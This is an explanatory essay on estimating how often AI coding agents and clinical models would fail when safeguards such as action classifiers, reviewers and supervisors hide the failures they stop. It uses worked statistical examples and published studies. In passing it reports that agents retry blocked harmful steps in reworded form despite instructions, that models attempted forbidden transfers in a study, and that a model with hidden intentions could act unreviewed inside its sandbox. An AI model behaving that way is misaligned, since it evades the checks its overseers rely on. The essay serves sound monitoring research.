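# Estimating rare failure rates of deployed AI systems when safeguards stop the failures before they are seen

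## How a safeguard hides the failures it prevents

AI systems that write code, drive cars or answer medical questions occasionally cause harm. Anyone deciding whether to deploy such a system wants to know how often it would do so. This is difficult to estimate, partly because the events are rare and partly because developers seldom let the systems run unguarded. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes classifiers, filters and monitors that developers use to detect signs of risky behaviour and intervene before it causes harm. Human supervisors and permission checks serve the same purpose. A *failure* is an event that would cause a specified harm if nothing intervened, and a *safeguard* is anything that stops a failure before it does harm. When a safeguard works, the harm does not occur and nobody can record it. Analysts have to estimate how often the system would have failed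 on its own from a log of interruptions that doesn't show what would have happened without them.

### One month of a coding agent

Suppose a company runs a coding agent, an AI system that writes and executes code for its users, and the agent takes 1,000,000 actions in a month. Of these, 200 are failures, which would, for example, delete files a user needs or send a password to an outside server. A classifier, a second model that reads each proposed action and decides whether to let it run, stops 83% of the failures. It also mistakenly stops 0.4% of the harmless actions. With these invented numbers, the month's actions divide as follows:

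| | Failures | Harmless actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 166 | 3,999 | 4,165 |
| Allowed to run | 34 | 995,801 | 995,835 |
| Total | 200 | 999,800 | 1,000,000 |

The *exposure*, or number of opportunities to fail, is 1,000,000 actions. The *unprotected rate*, the failures per unit of exposure if the safeguard were absent, is 200 per million. The classifier's *catch rate*, the share of failures it stops, is 83%, so its *miss rate* is 17%. Its *false-alarm rate*, the share of harmless events it stops, is 0.4%. There are 4,165 *stopped events*. The 34 *escaped failures*, those the classifier missed, give a *residual rate* of 34 per million.

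The company knows little of the table beyond the right-hand column. Its logs show how many actions the classifier stopped and how many ran, but not how many of each were failures. Users and engineers notice about a quarter of the failures that the classifier misses, so the company hears of 8 or 9 incidents in a month when the system failed 200 times, including the failures the classifier stopped.

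The count of stopped events is large and exact, but it hardly helps in estimating how many failures occurred. If the agent had committed no failures, the classifier would still have stopped 4,000 actions, and with 400 failures it would have stopped about 4,330. A false-alarm rate of 0.42% instead of 0.40% would add 200 stopped events, more than all the real failures add. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a filter for AI agents in production use, says that engineers can use allow and block rates to find cases worth examining, but not to estimate the filter's errors. Estimating those errors requires examples whose true status somebody has established independently. Agreement between the active filter and a trial version running beside it is no substitute, because both may be wrong about the same action.

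An incident log can also have few entries even when attempts are very frequent. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave older open-weight models a tool for making simulated bank transfers under a fixed limit. In one group of scenarios, a model attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of cases when the environment blocked them. In a separate run without blocking, it completed them in 41% of cases. Counting only completed violations would have missed most of the model's attempts. But the second rate is half the first, so it would be rash to assume that each blocked attempt represents exactly one harm averted.

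### Censoring, missing labels and under-reporting

The company's records fall short of the full table for several reasons, and it matters which one is at work because the remedies differ.

*Censoring* occurs when observation is cut off before the outcome of interest could occur. It affects all 4,165 stopped events. When the classifier refuses a command that would have wiped a directory, the directory survives, so there is no damage to find in the logs. A *missing label* is less serious, and means that a record exists but nobody has yet judged whether it shows a failure. The company could pay an engineer to label the stopped actions, although each label would still be an opinion about something that did not happen. *Under-reporting* concerns the 34 escaped failures, which did cause harm. The company's count missed 25 or 26 of them, which better monitoring or a thorough audit could find.

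The censoring in the example is also *informative*, meaning that cases more likely to fail are censored more often. The classifier is about 200 times as likely to stop a failure as a harmless action. An analyst who excludes the stopped actions and finds every failure among the remaining 995,835 will estimate a failure rate of 34 per million, about a sixth of the unprotected rate. More months of the same data would narrow the uncertainty around this estimate without correcting it.

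Statisticians who study epidemics have a standard model for under-reporting, and it extends to the classifier's misses. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) treats the true count as a draw from a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare and independent events. The recorded count is then a binomial draw from the true one, as if each event had a fixed chance of entering the records. If the true count has mean λE, where λ is the rate and E the exposure, and each event enters the records with probability π, the recorded count is again Poisson, with mean

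πλE.

The rate and the recording probability π appear only as a product, so the recorded count alone cannot separate them. *Multivariate Hierarchical Frameworks for Modelling Delayed Reporting in Count Data* (2019) notes that a low disease incidence with a high reporting rate fits the data as well as a high incidence with a low reporting rate. Separating the two requires outside information, such as a period with complete reporting or independent knowledge of π.

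In the coding example, a failure becomes an incident only if the classifier misses it and someone notices it, so π is 0.17 × 0.25, or 0.0425, and 200 failures produce 8.5 expected incidents. But 3,400 failures would also produce 8.5 expected incidents if the classifier missed 1% of them and people noticed a quarter of those. So would 17 failures if the classifier missed half of them and people noticed every one it missed.

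Drug-safety analysts, who work with voluntary reports of side effects, sometimes use a rough multiplier to allow for unreported cases. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends repeating the calculation with the observed cases multiplied by up to ten. For the coding agent, a factor of ten gives 85 failures. That more than covers the failures that got past the safeguard unnoticed, but it is less than half of the true 200 because the multiplier allows only for poor reporting, not for the failures the safeguard stopped.

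Even with the correct multiplier, one report more or less changes the estimate by about 24 failures, since 8 incidents divided by 0.0425 gives 188 and 9 gives 212. Under-reporting also obscures patterns over time. *Modelling Under-Reported Data* (2025) simulated series in which each count depends on the one before, as in an epidemic, and then removed events at random. The more events it removed, the weaker the dependence between successive counts appeared. Dividing every count by the true reporting probability does not restore that dependence, because rescaling all the counts equally leaves the correlation between them unchanged. A company could therefore correct its average failure count and still underestimate how much a bad week tends to lead to another.

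### A count without exposure is not a rate

Public discussion of AI incidents often considers only the number of incidents, not how much the systems were used. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that a doubling of reported harms could mean that systems fail more often, that reporting has improved, that detection is better, or that people use the systems twice as much. If the coding company hears of 17 incidents next month instead of 8 or 9, the agent's failure rate may have doubled, or the agent may have taken 2,000,000 actions. Users may have started to notice half of the escapes, or the classifier's miss rate may have risen from 17% to 34%. Each of these changes would produce the same incident count, and only the increase in actions would show up in a log of exposure.

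Santoro regards automated driving as the one area where the denominator is mostly available, because regulators can count miles driven as well as crashes. Health care is much harder, and the same harms yield a different rate depending on what one counts. One could count every output of a model, but a single hospital stay may generate hundreds that no clinician reads. One could count only the recommendations to which a clinician responds, but hospital records seldom flag these at present. Or one could count every patient encounter in which an AI system is active, but that would give a trivial use the same weight as a decisive one.

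The coding agent's failure rate is similarly ambiguous. If a typical task takes 50 actions, the month's million actions make up 20,000 tasks, and 200 failures amount to one per hundred tasks if no task contains two. If a new version takes 100 smaller actions per task and fails just as often per task, its failure rate per action halves, but users are no safer. Evaluators should therefore state the unit of exposure for any rate, and compare versions using a unit that the new version does not change.

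Even an accurate count of uses doesn't give a reliable failure rate if the failures are poorly counted. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that regulatory guidance on medicines advises against using rates from voluntary reports to estimate how often a side effect occurs, and prefers a simple rule based on trials in which the effect did not appear.

### What a clean record can show

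The rule answers a common question: how high could the rate be if nothing has gone wrong so far? Suppose that each of n trials independently produces the event with the same probability p. The number of events X then follows the binomial distribution,

P(X = k) = C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. For a clean record k is zero, and the formula reduces to

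P(X = 0) = (1 − p)^n.

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time. Any larger p would make it rarer still. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended that surgeons claiming zero mortality or even zero complications in keyhole operations use it for series of more than 30 patients.

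Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, retell an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 paper on the rule of three. An established contrast agent for X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in its first 167. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the new agent's risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the risk of the old agent. An agent exactly as risky as the old one would cause no serious reactions in 167 patients about 78% of the time, so the new agent's record is very weak evidence about which is safer.

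Winkler and colleagues argue, however, that using an upper bound as a best estimate can backfire. They describe a newborn who was the first to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the rule-of-three bound is used as the test's false-positive rate, the child's chance of having the disorder is 1.8%. If the rate is instead an average that also draws on experts' prior knowledge of the test, the chance is 5.3%. The upper bound seems the cautious choice, but a higher false-positive rate makes the disorder look less likely. They also use prior knowledge in the contrast agent example. An analyst who expects a risk like the old agent's, and thinks it 95% likely that the new risk is below 0.75%, should end with a 95% limit of 0.11% after the clean series. That is far below the rule-of-three bound of 1.8%, but much of the difference comes from the prior expectation,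 and a different expectation would change the result. A new AI system may have no comparable predecessor on which to base one.

The rule also assumes that somebody would have seen the event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers who encounter a claim of zero events to check how thorough the detection was, how many patients the study followed, and for how long. The rule further assumes that trials are independent, which may not be true of a coding agent's actions. If one misunderstanding at the start of a task can spoil all 50 actions that follow, the million actions provide an amount of information closer to that from 20,000 independent trials.

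### Why a better safeguard makes a clean record less informative

Imagine now that the company has a month of 1,000,000 actions with no escaped failures, and that it would have noticed any. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 per million. But the bound applies to the event that the company was in a position to observe, which is an escape, so it limits the residual rate. Write m for the miss rate and p for the unprotected rate. Each action then leads to an escape with probability mp, the rule says that mp is at most 3/n, and division gives

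p ≤ 3/(nm).

For the same clean record, the unprotected rate is at most about 18 per million if the miss rate is 17%, but could be as high as 300 per million if the miss rate is 1%. The table also shows the case where people notice only a quarter of the escapes, which multiplies every bound by four.

| Share of failures missed | Bound on the unprotected rate if people notice every escape | Bound if they notice a quarter |
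|---|---|---|
| 100% (no safeguard) | 3 per million | 12 per million |
| 17% | 18 per million | 71 per million |
| 5% | 60 per million | 240 per million |
| 1% | 300 per million | 1,200 per million |

A clean month is evidence against a high unprotected failure rate only to the extent that a high rate would have made a clean month unlikely. Suppose a system fails 200 times per million without a safeguard. An average of 34 failures would escape the weaker classifier, so the chance of seeing none is negligible. Only two would escape the stronger one on average, and between 13% and 14% of months would have no escapes. With a perfect safeguard, every month would be clean regardless of the unprotected rate, so a clean record would provide no evidence about that rate.

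None of this counts against the better classifier, whose users still face at most 3 harms per million actions. The bound of 300 per million is higher because the company knows less about the agent, not because the agent was found to be worse. That uncertainty matters when the company considers loosening the classifier, moves the agent somewhere the classifier does not run, or faces an attacker who has learned to evade it. To establish the bound of 18 per million behind the better classifier, the company would need about 17 million clean actions.

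Dividing by the miss rate also requires the company to know it, and a low miss rate is hard to measure. If tests place it between 0.5% and 2%, the upper bound on the unprotected rate lies anywhere from 150 to 600 per million. If the classifier instead catches all of 300 test failures, the rule of three puts its miss rate at no more than 1%. But the division needs a lower bound on the miss rate, and a test with no misses doesn't provide one above zero.

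### The same effect in intensive care

Hospitals face this problem with models that predict which patients will deteriorate. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a model that forecasts whether patients with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors who see a high forecast give fluids and hydrocortisone at once. If the treatment works, fewer high-risk patients develop low blood pressure than the model predicted. Suppose the model gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk and treatment prevents three-quarters of the cases. Ten patients deteriorate instead of the predicted forty, so the forecasts look four times too high, although they may have been exactly right about what would have happened without treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues note that a model may look least accurate when treatment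 is most effective.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove a result that sharpens this. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it assigns a 30% risk, 30% do have the event, and likewise for every other figure. They show that a model calibrated both before and after doctors begin to act on it has changed no treatment that made a difference to anyone's outcome. Good calibration after deployment, which hospitals usually take as reassurance, is then a sign that the model was useless for deciding treatment. The same authors warn against withdrawing a beneficial policy because its accuracy fell.

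Falling accuracy is not always good news, and feedback can also make a model look better, as Balcarcel and colleagues describe. Suppose that a hospital denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A patient with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant has a predicted chance of 9%, receives no ECMO and dies. After retraining on several years of such deaths, the model puts the chance for similar patients at zero. The refusal of treatment that the model triggers produces the outcome it predicted, so the records appear to support the mistaken prediction.

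Retraining does damage in the first kind of loop as well. In *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions*, Dyagilev and Saria (2015) simulated a simple disease in which either a high temperature or a high white-cell count can lead to death, and trained a standard statistical model to predict which patients would die. They scored the model by the chance that it ranks a patient who died above one who survived, so random guessing would score 0.5. When no patients were treated in either the training or the test data, the model scored 0.974. When the training data came from a hospital that often treated high temperatures, and the test data from one that treated only high white-cell counts, the score fell to 0.510. The model had learned that a high temperature carried little risk, because doctors in the training data had so often cured patients who had one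 before they could die.

Another simulation, based on real patient data, supports the same conclusion. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarises a study that used 130,000 critical-care admissions to simulate deploying a model that predicts death. After one retraining on records that its own use had altered, the model lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly predicts will survive. The coding company would run a similar risk if it retrained its classifier on a log that records every stopped action as having caused no harm.

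## Choosing which failure rate to estimate

In the coding company's month, 200 actions per million were failures and 34 per million did harm. An engineer could report either number as the agent's failure rate, and the right one depends on what the company has to decide.

If the company is considering switching the classifier off, or running the agent somewhere the classifier doesn't work, it needs the unprotected rate of 200 per million. To forecast next month's harm with the classifier still in place, it needs the residual rate of 34 per million. If it confuses the two, it will either overestimate next month's harm by a factor of about six or underestimate the risk of running without the classifier by the same factor.

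A company deciding whether to change the classifier's threshold, the level of suspicion at which it stops an action, needs to estimate the residual rate under the new rule. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI developer Anthropic, gives real figures for a similar choice. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a classifier with two stages. A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage reconsiders only those. Together they miss 17% of dangerous actions and stop 0.4% of harmless ones, the same rates as in the coding example. The first stage alone misses 6.6% of dangerous actions but stops 8.5% of harmless ones. If the coding company used only the first stage, about 13 failures would escape each month instead of 34, but the classifier would stop about 85,000 harmless actions instead of 4,000. The reduction in escaped failures is less certain than the increase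 in false alarms, because Anthropic measured the miss rates on 52 real dangerous actions and the false-alarm rates on 10,000 ordinary ones.

The company's records are more useful for deciding whether to tighten the threshold than whether to loosen it. The actions a stricter threshold would stop have been running until now, so the company can look up what they did. A looser threshold would release actions that the classifier has always stopped, and nobody has seen what those would do.

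### Four ways to treat an intervention

Medical statisticians face a similar choice, because many patients start a treatment after a doctor has predicted their outcome but before the outcome occurs. van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, adapted four strategies from a guideline on clinical trials. They illustrated them with 2,045 Dutch patients who began dialysis for kidney failure, 749 of whom later received a transplant. For a 50-year-old starting haemodialysis, the ten-year figures are:

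- If analysts *ignore treatment*, they count every death, including deaths after a transplant. The risk is about 43%.
- If they *count treatment as an outcome*, they ask how many patients either die or receive a transplant. About 95% do.
- If they *count only untreated time*, they count deaths that occur before any transplant. The risk is about 34%.
- If they *imagine treatment absent*, they estimate how many would die if nobody received a transplant. The risk is 59–62%, depending on the method.

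For the coding agent, a stop by the classifier corresponds to the transplant and harm to death, and the period ends when the task ends. Suppose that 6 of the 34 escaped failures came after the classifier had stopped another action in the same task. In the table below, T is the time until harm, V is the time until the first stop, h is the length of the task, and T₀ is the time until harm if the classifier never stopped anything. The formulas give the probability for one task, and the last column gives the total number of events in the month.

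| Strategy | Probability | What the company counts | Events per million actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore treatment | P(T ≤ h) | All harm, before or after a stop | 34 |
| Count treatment as an outcome | P(min(T, V) ≤ h) | Harm and stops | 4,199 |
| Count only untreated time | P(T ≤ h and T < V) | Harm with no earlier stop in the task | 28 |
| Imagine treatment absent | P(T₀ ≤ h) | Harm that would occur with no stops | 200 |

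Ignoring the classifier's stops gives the residual rate, which is too low to use when deciding whether to remove the classifier. Van Geloven and colleagues describe the same problem with QRISK3, a model that predicts the ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke. Its developers excluded people who already took statins but ignored statins that people started later. A doctor who reads its output as the risk without statins will underestimate that risk and may prescribe statins to too few people.

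Counting stops as outcomes gives a figure that is far too high for either decision, because 96% of the stops in the example are false alarms. It can also rank systems in the wrong order, since an agent that runs many harmless commands resembling dangerous ones would score worse than an agent that occasionally deletes a database. Counting stops makes sense when the stops are themselves a problem, or when nearly every stop prevented an imminent failure.

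Counting only untreated time gives 28. This omits the six failures that followed a stop, so it is too low even as a forecast of present harm. The company can still use it to see how often harm occurs without an earlier stop to warn anyone. Doctors use the equivalent figure for patients on a transplant waiting list, who want to know their chance of dying before an organ becomes available.

The unprotected rate is the failure rate the system would have without the classifier, so it is too high as a forecast of present harm. It is also the only one of the four rates that the company could not count even with perfect monitoring. In medical studies, analysts sometimes unintentionally try to estimate the equivalent rate when they end a patient's follow-up at the moment of treatment. This is correct only if treated patients would otherwise have had the same prospects as similar patients who remained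 untreated. A classifier that is 200 times as likely to stop a failure as a harmless action badly violates that condition, although weighting methods can sometimes correct for this.

The other three figures are easier to obtain, but they hold only while the policy that produced them stays the same. If the company loosens its classifier because the residual rate is 34 per million, the residual rate will no longer be 34. The unprotected rate would not change, which is why van Geloven and colleagues recommend the fourth strategy for decisions about starting treatment, despite the assumptions it requires. They also advise researchers to choose the strategy before the analysis, so that it isn't determined by their choice of software or method.

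### How often medical studies answered the wrong question

Many researchers have not made this choice explicitly. *Treatment use in prognostic model research* (Pajouheshnia, Damen and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 302 articles on models that predict cardiovascular disease. Of these, 91 (30%) gave no information about treatments that could have lowered the patients' risk, another 80 (26%) counted treatment as an outcome, and 79 excluded treated people from the analysis. Only three reported changes in medication during follow-up. In the 124 articles that developed a new model, no model included changes in treatment during follow-up.

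Omitting a treatment is sometimes reasonable. Pajouheshnia and colleagues distinguish *guided* treatments, which doctors will use the model to decide whether to prescribe, from *background* treatments, which patients receive anyway. A model for prescribing statins should predict the risk without statins, but it can treat aspirin as part of ordinary care. The coding company can make the same distinction. If it is deciding only about the classifier, users who review the agent's work are background, and the unprotected rate is the rate without the classifier but with their review. That rate would be too low for an agent that runs overnight with nobody reviewing its work.

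*The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* (Prosepe, Groenwold and colleagues, 2022) compared what 33 Covid-19 prediction models estimated with the uses their developers recommended. The two did not match for 21 models. Developers recommended all 21 for decisions about starting treatment, which require the risk without that treatment, but 17 of the models ignored treatment and four counted it as an outcome. It was unclear what another seven models estimated. The remaining five matched, and all five were meant to predict a combined outcome.

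Prosepe and colleagues also applied the four strategies to 22,251 Dutch hospital patients, with intensive care as the treatment. For a 75-year-old man with two other medical conditions, the estimated 28-day risk was 46% if the analysts counted admission to intensive care as an outcome alongside death, 40% if they ignored admission, 39% if they assumed intensive care was unavailable, and 33% if they counted only deaths before admission. The 39% estimate should have been higher than the 40% one, because removing intensive care ought to increase deaths. Prosepe and colleagues attribute the error to missing data on patients' oxygen saturation and breathing rate. A company whose log omits whatever triggered the classifier would have the same difficulty, even if it chose the right failure rate to estimate.

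### Repeated attempts and the unit of counting

An agent may try again after a safeguard stops it. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment, and a separate agent reviews actions that would reach outside it. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, the reviewer checks 720 and denies seven. Codex continues by a safer route after four of the denials and stops to ask the user after the other three.

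After a block, an agent may also retry the same harmful step in a different form, despite instructions not to, so one failure can produce several stopped events. Suppose that 200 of the coding company's tasks each contain one harmful step, and that these tasks fall in 160 sessions, or sittings with a user. The table compares an agent that gives up after one block with an agent that tries up to three times, assuming the classifier has an independent 17% chance of missing each attempt.

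| | Gives up after one block | Makes up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Failures stopped | 166 | 418 |
| Failures escaped | 34 | 86 |
| All failures, counted as actions | 200 | 504 |
| Tasks with at least one failure | 200 | 200 |
| Sessions with at least one failure | 160 | 160 |

Counting actions would overstate the persistent agent's unprotected rate, putting it at 504 per million. Without the classifier, the first attempt would have succeeded and the agent would have had no reason to repeat it, so there would have been only 200 failures. Counting tasks avoids this error but has a smaller flaw, since a task with two unrelated failures counts only once.

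Repeated attempts also make the classifier less effective than its miss rate implies. It misses 17% of attempts, but 43% of the harmful steps eventually get through. The 43% is probably too high for a real classifier, which will often block a reworded version of an action it has just blocked. Even so, an evaluator who measures the miss rate on single actions and applies it to whole tasks will underestimate the harm.

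Developers limit how long an agent can keep trying after denials. Claude Code asks the user to step in after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex abandons its current turn (the work it does in response to one message) after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. These limits reduce harm but also cut the record short, so the log contains three denials whether the agent would have tried four times or forty.

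Published denial rates are hard to compare because they use different units. The seven denials that Trębacz and colleagues describe are 0.07% of all actions and about 1% of reviewed actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a denial, and offers this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but false alarms alone could produce that rate. If the classifier stops 0.4% of harmless actions and checks 26 harmless actions in a session, it has a 10% chance of stopping at least one of them.

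Comparing rates per action, per task and per session can show why a count has changed. If a new version of the agent has more stopped events per action, but the same share of tasks contains one, it is probably retrying more often. If the share of tasks rises while the share of sessions stays level, the extra stops are occurring in sessions that already had one, perhaps because a misunderstanding carries over from task to task. This comparison requires records that link actions together. When Anthropic studied customers' agents on its public API, it analysed each tool call (a command issued by an agent) in isolation and could not reconstruct longer sequences. In Claude Code, its own product, it could link requests across sessions.

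### Behaviour that changes with the safeguard

Estimating the failure rate without a safeguard also requires an assumption that statisticians call *consistency*. In van Geloven and colleagues' medical setting, it means that a patient who goes untreated today has the same risk as they would in a world without the treatment. The assumption fails if people take fewer risks when they know that no treatment exists. Van Geloven and colleagues do not think this is usually a serious obstacle in medicine. It deserves more attention with AI agents, because the agent may change its behavior in response to the safeguard, as Yu and colleagues' simulated bank transfers suggested, and its users may too.

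If the coding company replaced its classifier with manual approval, its users might catch more failures or fewer, and the number of prompts they saw would affect how many. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. These percentages may not apply to real work, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose.

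Users may also become more watchful in other ways. The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code interrupt about 5% of its work steps, compared with 9% for experienced users, who more often let it work without approving each action. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to intervening when something goes wrong. These figures compare different groups of users, so they do not show that any individual would become more watchful after losing a safeguard.

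A safeguard can also change how much work the system does and what kind. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with the classifier than under the previous default. People who can leave an agent alone for hours may give it larger tasks, which may offer different opportunities to fail. Without the classifier, the company might see fewer actions per month and a different failure rate per action.

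The company also cannot simply compare users who have the safeguard with users who have turned it off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. The users who choose this mode may be more experienced, have less to protect, or be working on something they can easily undo. Their failure rate would be a poor estimate of everyone else's failure rate without the safeguard.

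"The same system without the classifier" could therefore mean at least two things. The company could switch the classifier off without telling anyone, so that users and their tasks stay the same at first. This is the case to use for judging how much the classifier currently prevents, and replaying recorded conversations can approximate part of it. Or the company could announce the change and let people adapt, which is the case to use for a permanent removal. A usable definition would specify, for example, the current version of the agent, the current mix of tasks, the classifier off, the sandbox still on, users informed, and harm measured per task over three months. It should also specify whether the agent's instructions still mention the classifier, since the agent may behave differently if they say its actions are checked.

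### What to log in advance

The company can't reconstruct most of the necessary information afterwards, so it has to collect it before it knows which rate it will need.

| What to record | Why the company needs it |
|---|---|
| The classifier's score for every action it checks, including those it allows | To work out which actions a different threshold would stop |
| The threshold in force at the time | To tell a change in the agent from a change in the rule |
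| The versions of the agent, the classifier and their instructions | To avoid combining records from different systems |
| The reason for each stop, and who or what made the decision | To separate suspected failures from timeouts, fixed rules and users changing their minds |
| The action itself and what the agent did next | To judge the stopped action and to recognise repeated attempts |
| All actions, tasks and sessions, checked or unchecked | To calculate a rate in any of these units |

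Commercial agents already record some of this. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes identifiers that link each action to the user's prompt and session, and timestamps that put events in order. A rejected action never runs and so produces no result record, which means an analyst who works only from results will miss it. The fields Anthropic lists for permission decisions include the tool's name, whether the decision was to accept or reject, and whether it came from a user or an automatic rule. An analyst could use those fields to count rejections, but not to work out what a different threshold would have done. To judge whether a stopped command was dangerous, a reviewer would need the detailed inputs to each tool, which are logged only if an administrator turns on an extra setting.

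The reason for a stop matters because a stop may not reflect a judgement that the action was dangerous. OpenAI reports timeouts separately from denials, and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove an action unsafe. Codex users can also approve one retry of an action that the reviewer denied. If the reviewer then allows it, the company can see the outcome of an action it had stopped, although users will mostly choose actions they believe to be harmless. OpenAI (2026) notes that ordinary security logs record that a process started or a file changed, but not why. Its security team therefore also consults the user's original request and the approval decisions.

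Exposure has to include the actions that no safeguard examined. In the Codex illustration, 9,280 of the 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox and are never reviewed. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model with hidden intentions could act there without triggering a review. A log of the 720 reviewed actions could be used to estimate how often the agent fails when it asks to leave the sandbox, but not how often it fails in the other 93% of its work.

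## Reweighting records in which some outcomes were cut off

An analyst with a good log can sometimes correct for what a safeguard has hidden without running new tests. The analyst uses tasks that ran to the end to represent similar tasks that the safeguard stopped. Statisticians developed these methods largely for patients who leave a medical study early, and how well the methods work depends on why the patients left.

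### The hazard and the Kaplan-Meier estimate

Suppose the coding company lets its agent work on 100 long tasks overnight, and a human supervisor interrupts some of them. The *hazard* is the chance that a task fails in a given hour if it was still running when the hour began.

| Hour | Running at the start | Failures | Hazard | Interruptions at the end of the hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 2% | 38 |
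| 2 | 60 | 3 | 5% | 17 |
| 3 | 40 | 2 | 5% | 0 |

Seven tasks failed, but 7% is too low an estimate of how many would fail in three hours without the supervisor, because 55 tasks did not have the full three hours in which to go wrong. The *Kaplan-Meier estimate*, the standard method for such records, uses each task for as long as it ran. If n_j tasks are running at the start of hour j and d_j of them fail during it, the estimated chance of getting through t hours without a failure is

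S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − d_t/n_t).

Here that is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.884, so about 11.6% of tasks would fail within three hours if nobody interrupted them. The method in effect adds 4.6 failures among the 55 interrupted tasks by assuming they would have failed at the same hourly rate as the tasks still running.

This is reasonable if the supervisor interrupts tasks to free up a server, but not if it interrupts tasks because they look dangerous. If 20 of the 55 would have failed, the true figure is 27%, and the Kaplan-Meier estimate is less than half of that. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* describes a similar bias in studies of how long patients stay on a drug. Patients whose drug isn't working are more likely to stop taking it, and may also be more likely to move to another hospital, where the study can't follow them. This kind of bias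 can also make an estimate too high. Covid-19 patients leave hospital when they recover, so an analyst who treats discharge as ordinary censoring will overestimate how deadly the disease is.

### Why the log cannot settle whether stops and failures are related

Interruption and failure are *competing events* because whichever happens first prevents the other. *Competing Risks* (Rodríguez, 2001) gives the example of women with an intrauterine device, who may become pregnant by accident, expel the device, or have it removed. Once a doctor has removed the device, nobody can find out whether it would have failed.

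Tsiatis (1975), in *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks*, proved that the times and types of events alone can't reveal whether the supervisor's interruptions are related to the failures they pre-empt. Let T₀ be the time at which a task would fail if nobody stopped it, and V the time at which the supervisor would stop it if it had not failed. The log records only the earlier of the two and which one it was. Any pattern of such records could come from a pair of independent times, and also from many dependent pairs. A perfect fit from a model that assumes independence is therefore no evidence that the assumption is true, because such a model can fit any log.

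Tsiatis illustrated the size of the possible error with the formula

P(T₀ > s and V > t) = exp(−λs − μt − δst),

where λ = 0.1, μ = 0.2 and δ controls the dependence between the two times. The true chance of avoiding a failure up to time t is exp(−λt), regardless of δ. An analyst who assumes independence will instead arrive at exp(−λt − δt²/2), even with unlimited data. If δ is 0.02, the true chance of avoiding a failure up to time 10 is 37% and the analyst's answer is 14%. This analyst overestimates the risk, because in the formula the tasks that would have lasted longest tend to be the ones stopped early. A supervisor who reacts to danger produces the opposite dependence, and an underestimate.

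Recording characteristics of each task can help. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which the result no longer holds once these characteristics are included. It covers two standard families of model, one in which the characteristics multiply the hazard and one in which they speed up or slow down the time to failure. The analyst then has to assume that the model has the right form instead of assuming that the two times are independent. Analysts more commonly assume that stops and failures are independent among tasks with the same recorded characteristics. This assumption is weaker than independence across all tasks, and better logging makes it more plausible.

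### Weighting each task by its chance of being left alone

*Inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting* relies on this weaker assumption. *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis* sets out the procedure for clinical trials, and it carries over to an agent's tasks as follows:

1. Divide each task into intervals, and record whatever might have prompted a stop and might also predict a failure.
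2. Among tasks still running at the start of each interval, fit a model of the chance of a stop, given everything recorded so far.
3. For each task, multiply together its chances of not being stopped in each interval up to the present.
4. Give the task a weight of one divided by that product. A stopped task has a weight of zero from the moment of the stop.
5. Calculate the failure rate from the weighted tasks.

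If p₁, p₂ and so on are the estimated chances of a stop in successive intervals, the weight after k intervals is

W = 1 / [(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_k)].

A task that faced a 10%, then a 20%, then a 50% chance of being stopped had a 36% chance of getting through all three intervals. If it got through, it counts as about 2.8 tasks (1/0.36).

The calculation is easiest to follow with a single interval. Suppose the company runs 1,000 tasks and the log marks each as low-risk or high-risk.

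| | Low-risk | High-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share that would fail if left alone | 1% | 20% | |
| Failures if nobody interrupted | 9 | 20 | 29 |
| Share the supervisor interrupts | 10% | 80% | |
| Tasks that run to the end | 810 | 20 | 830 |
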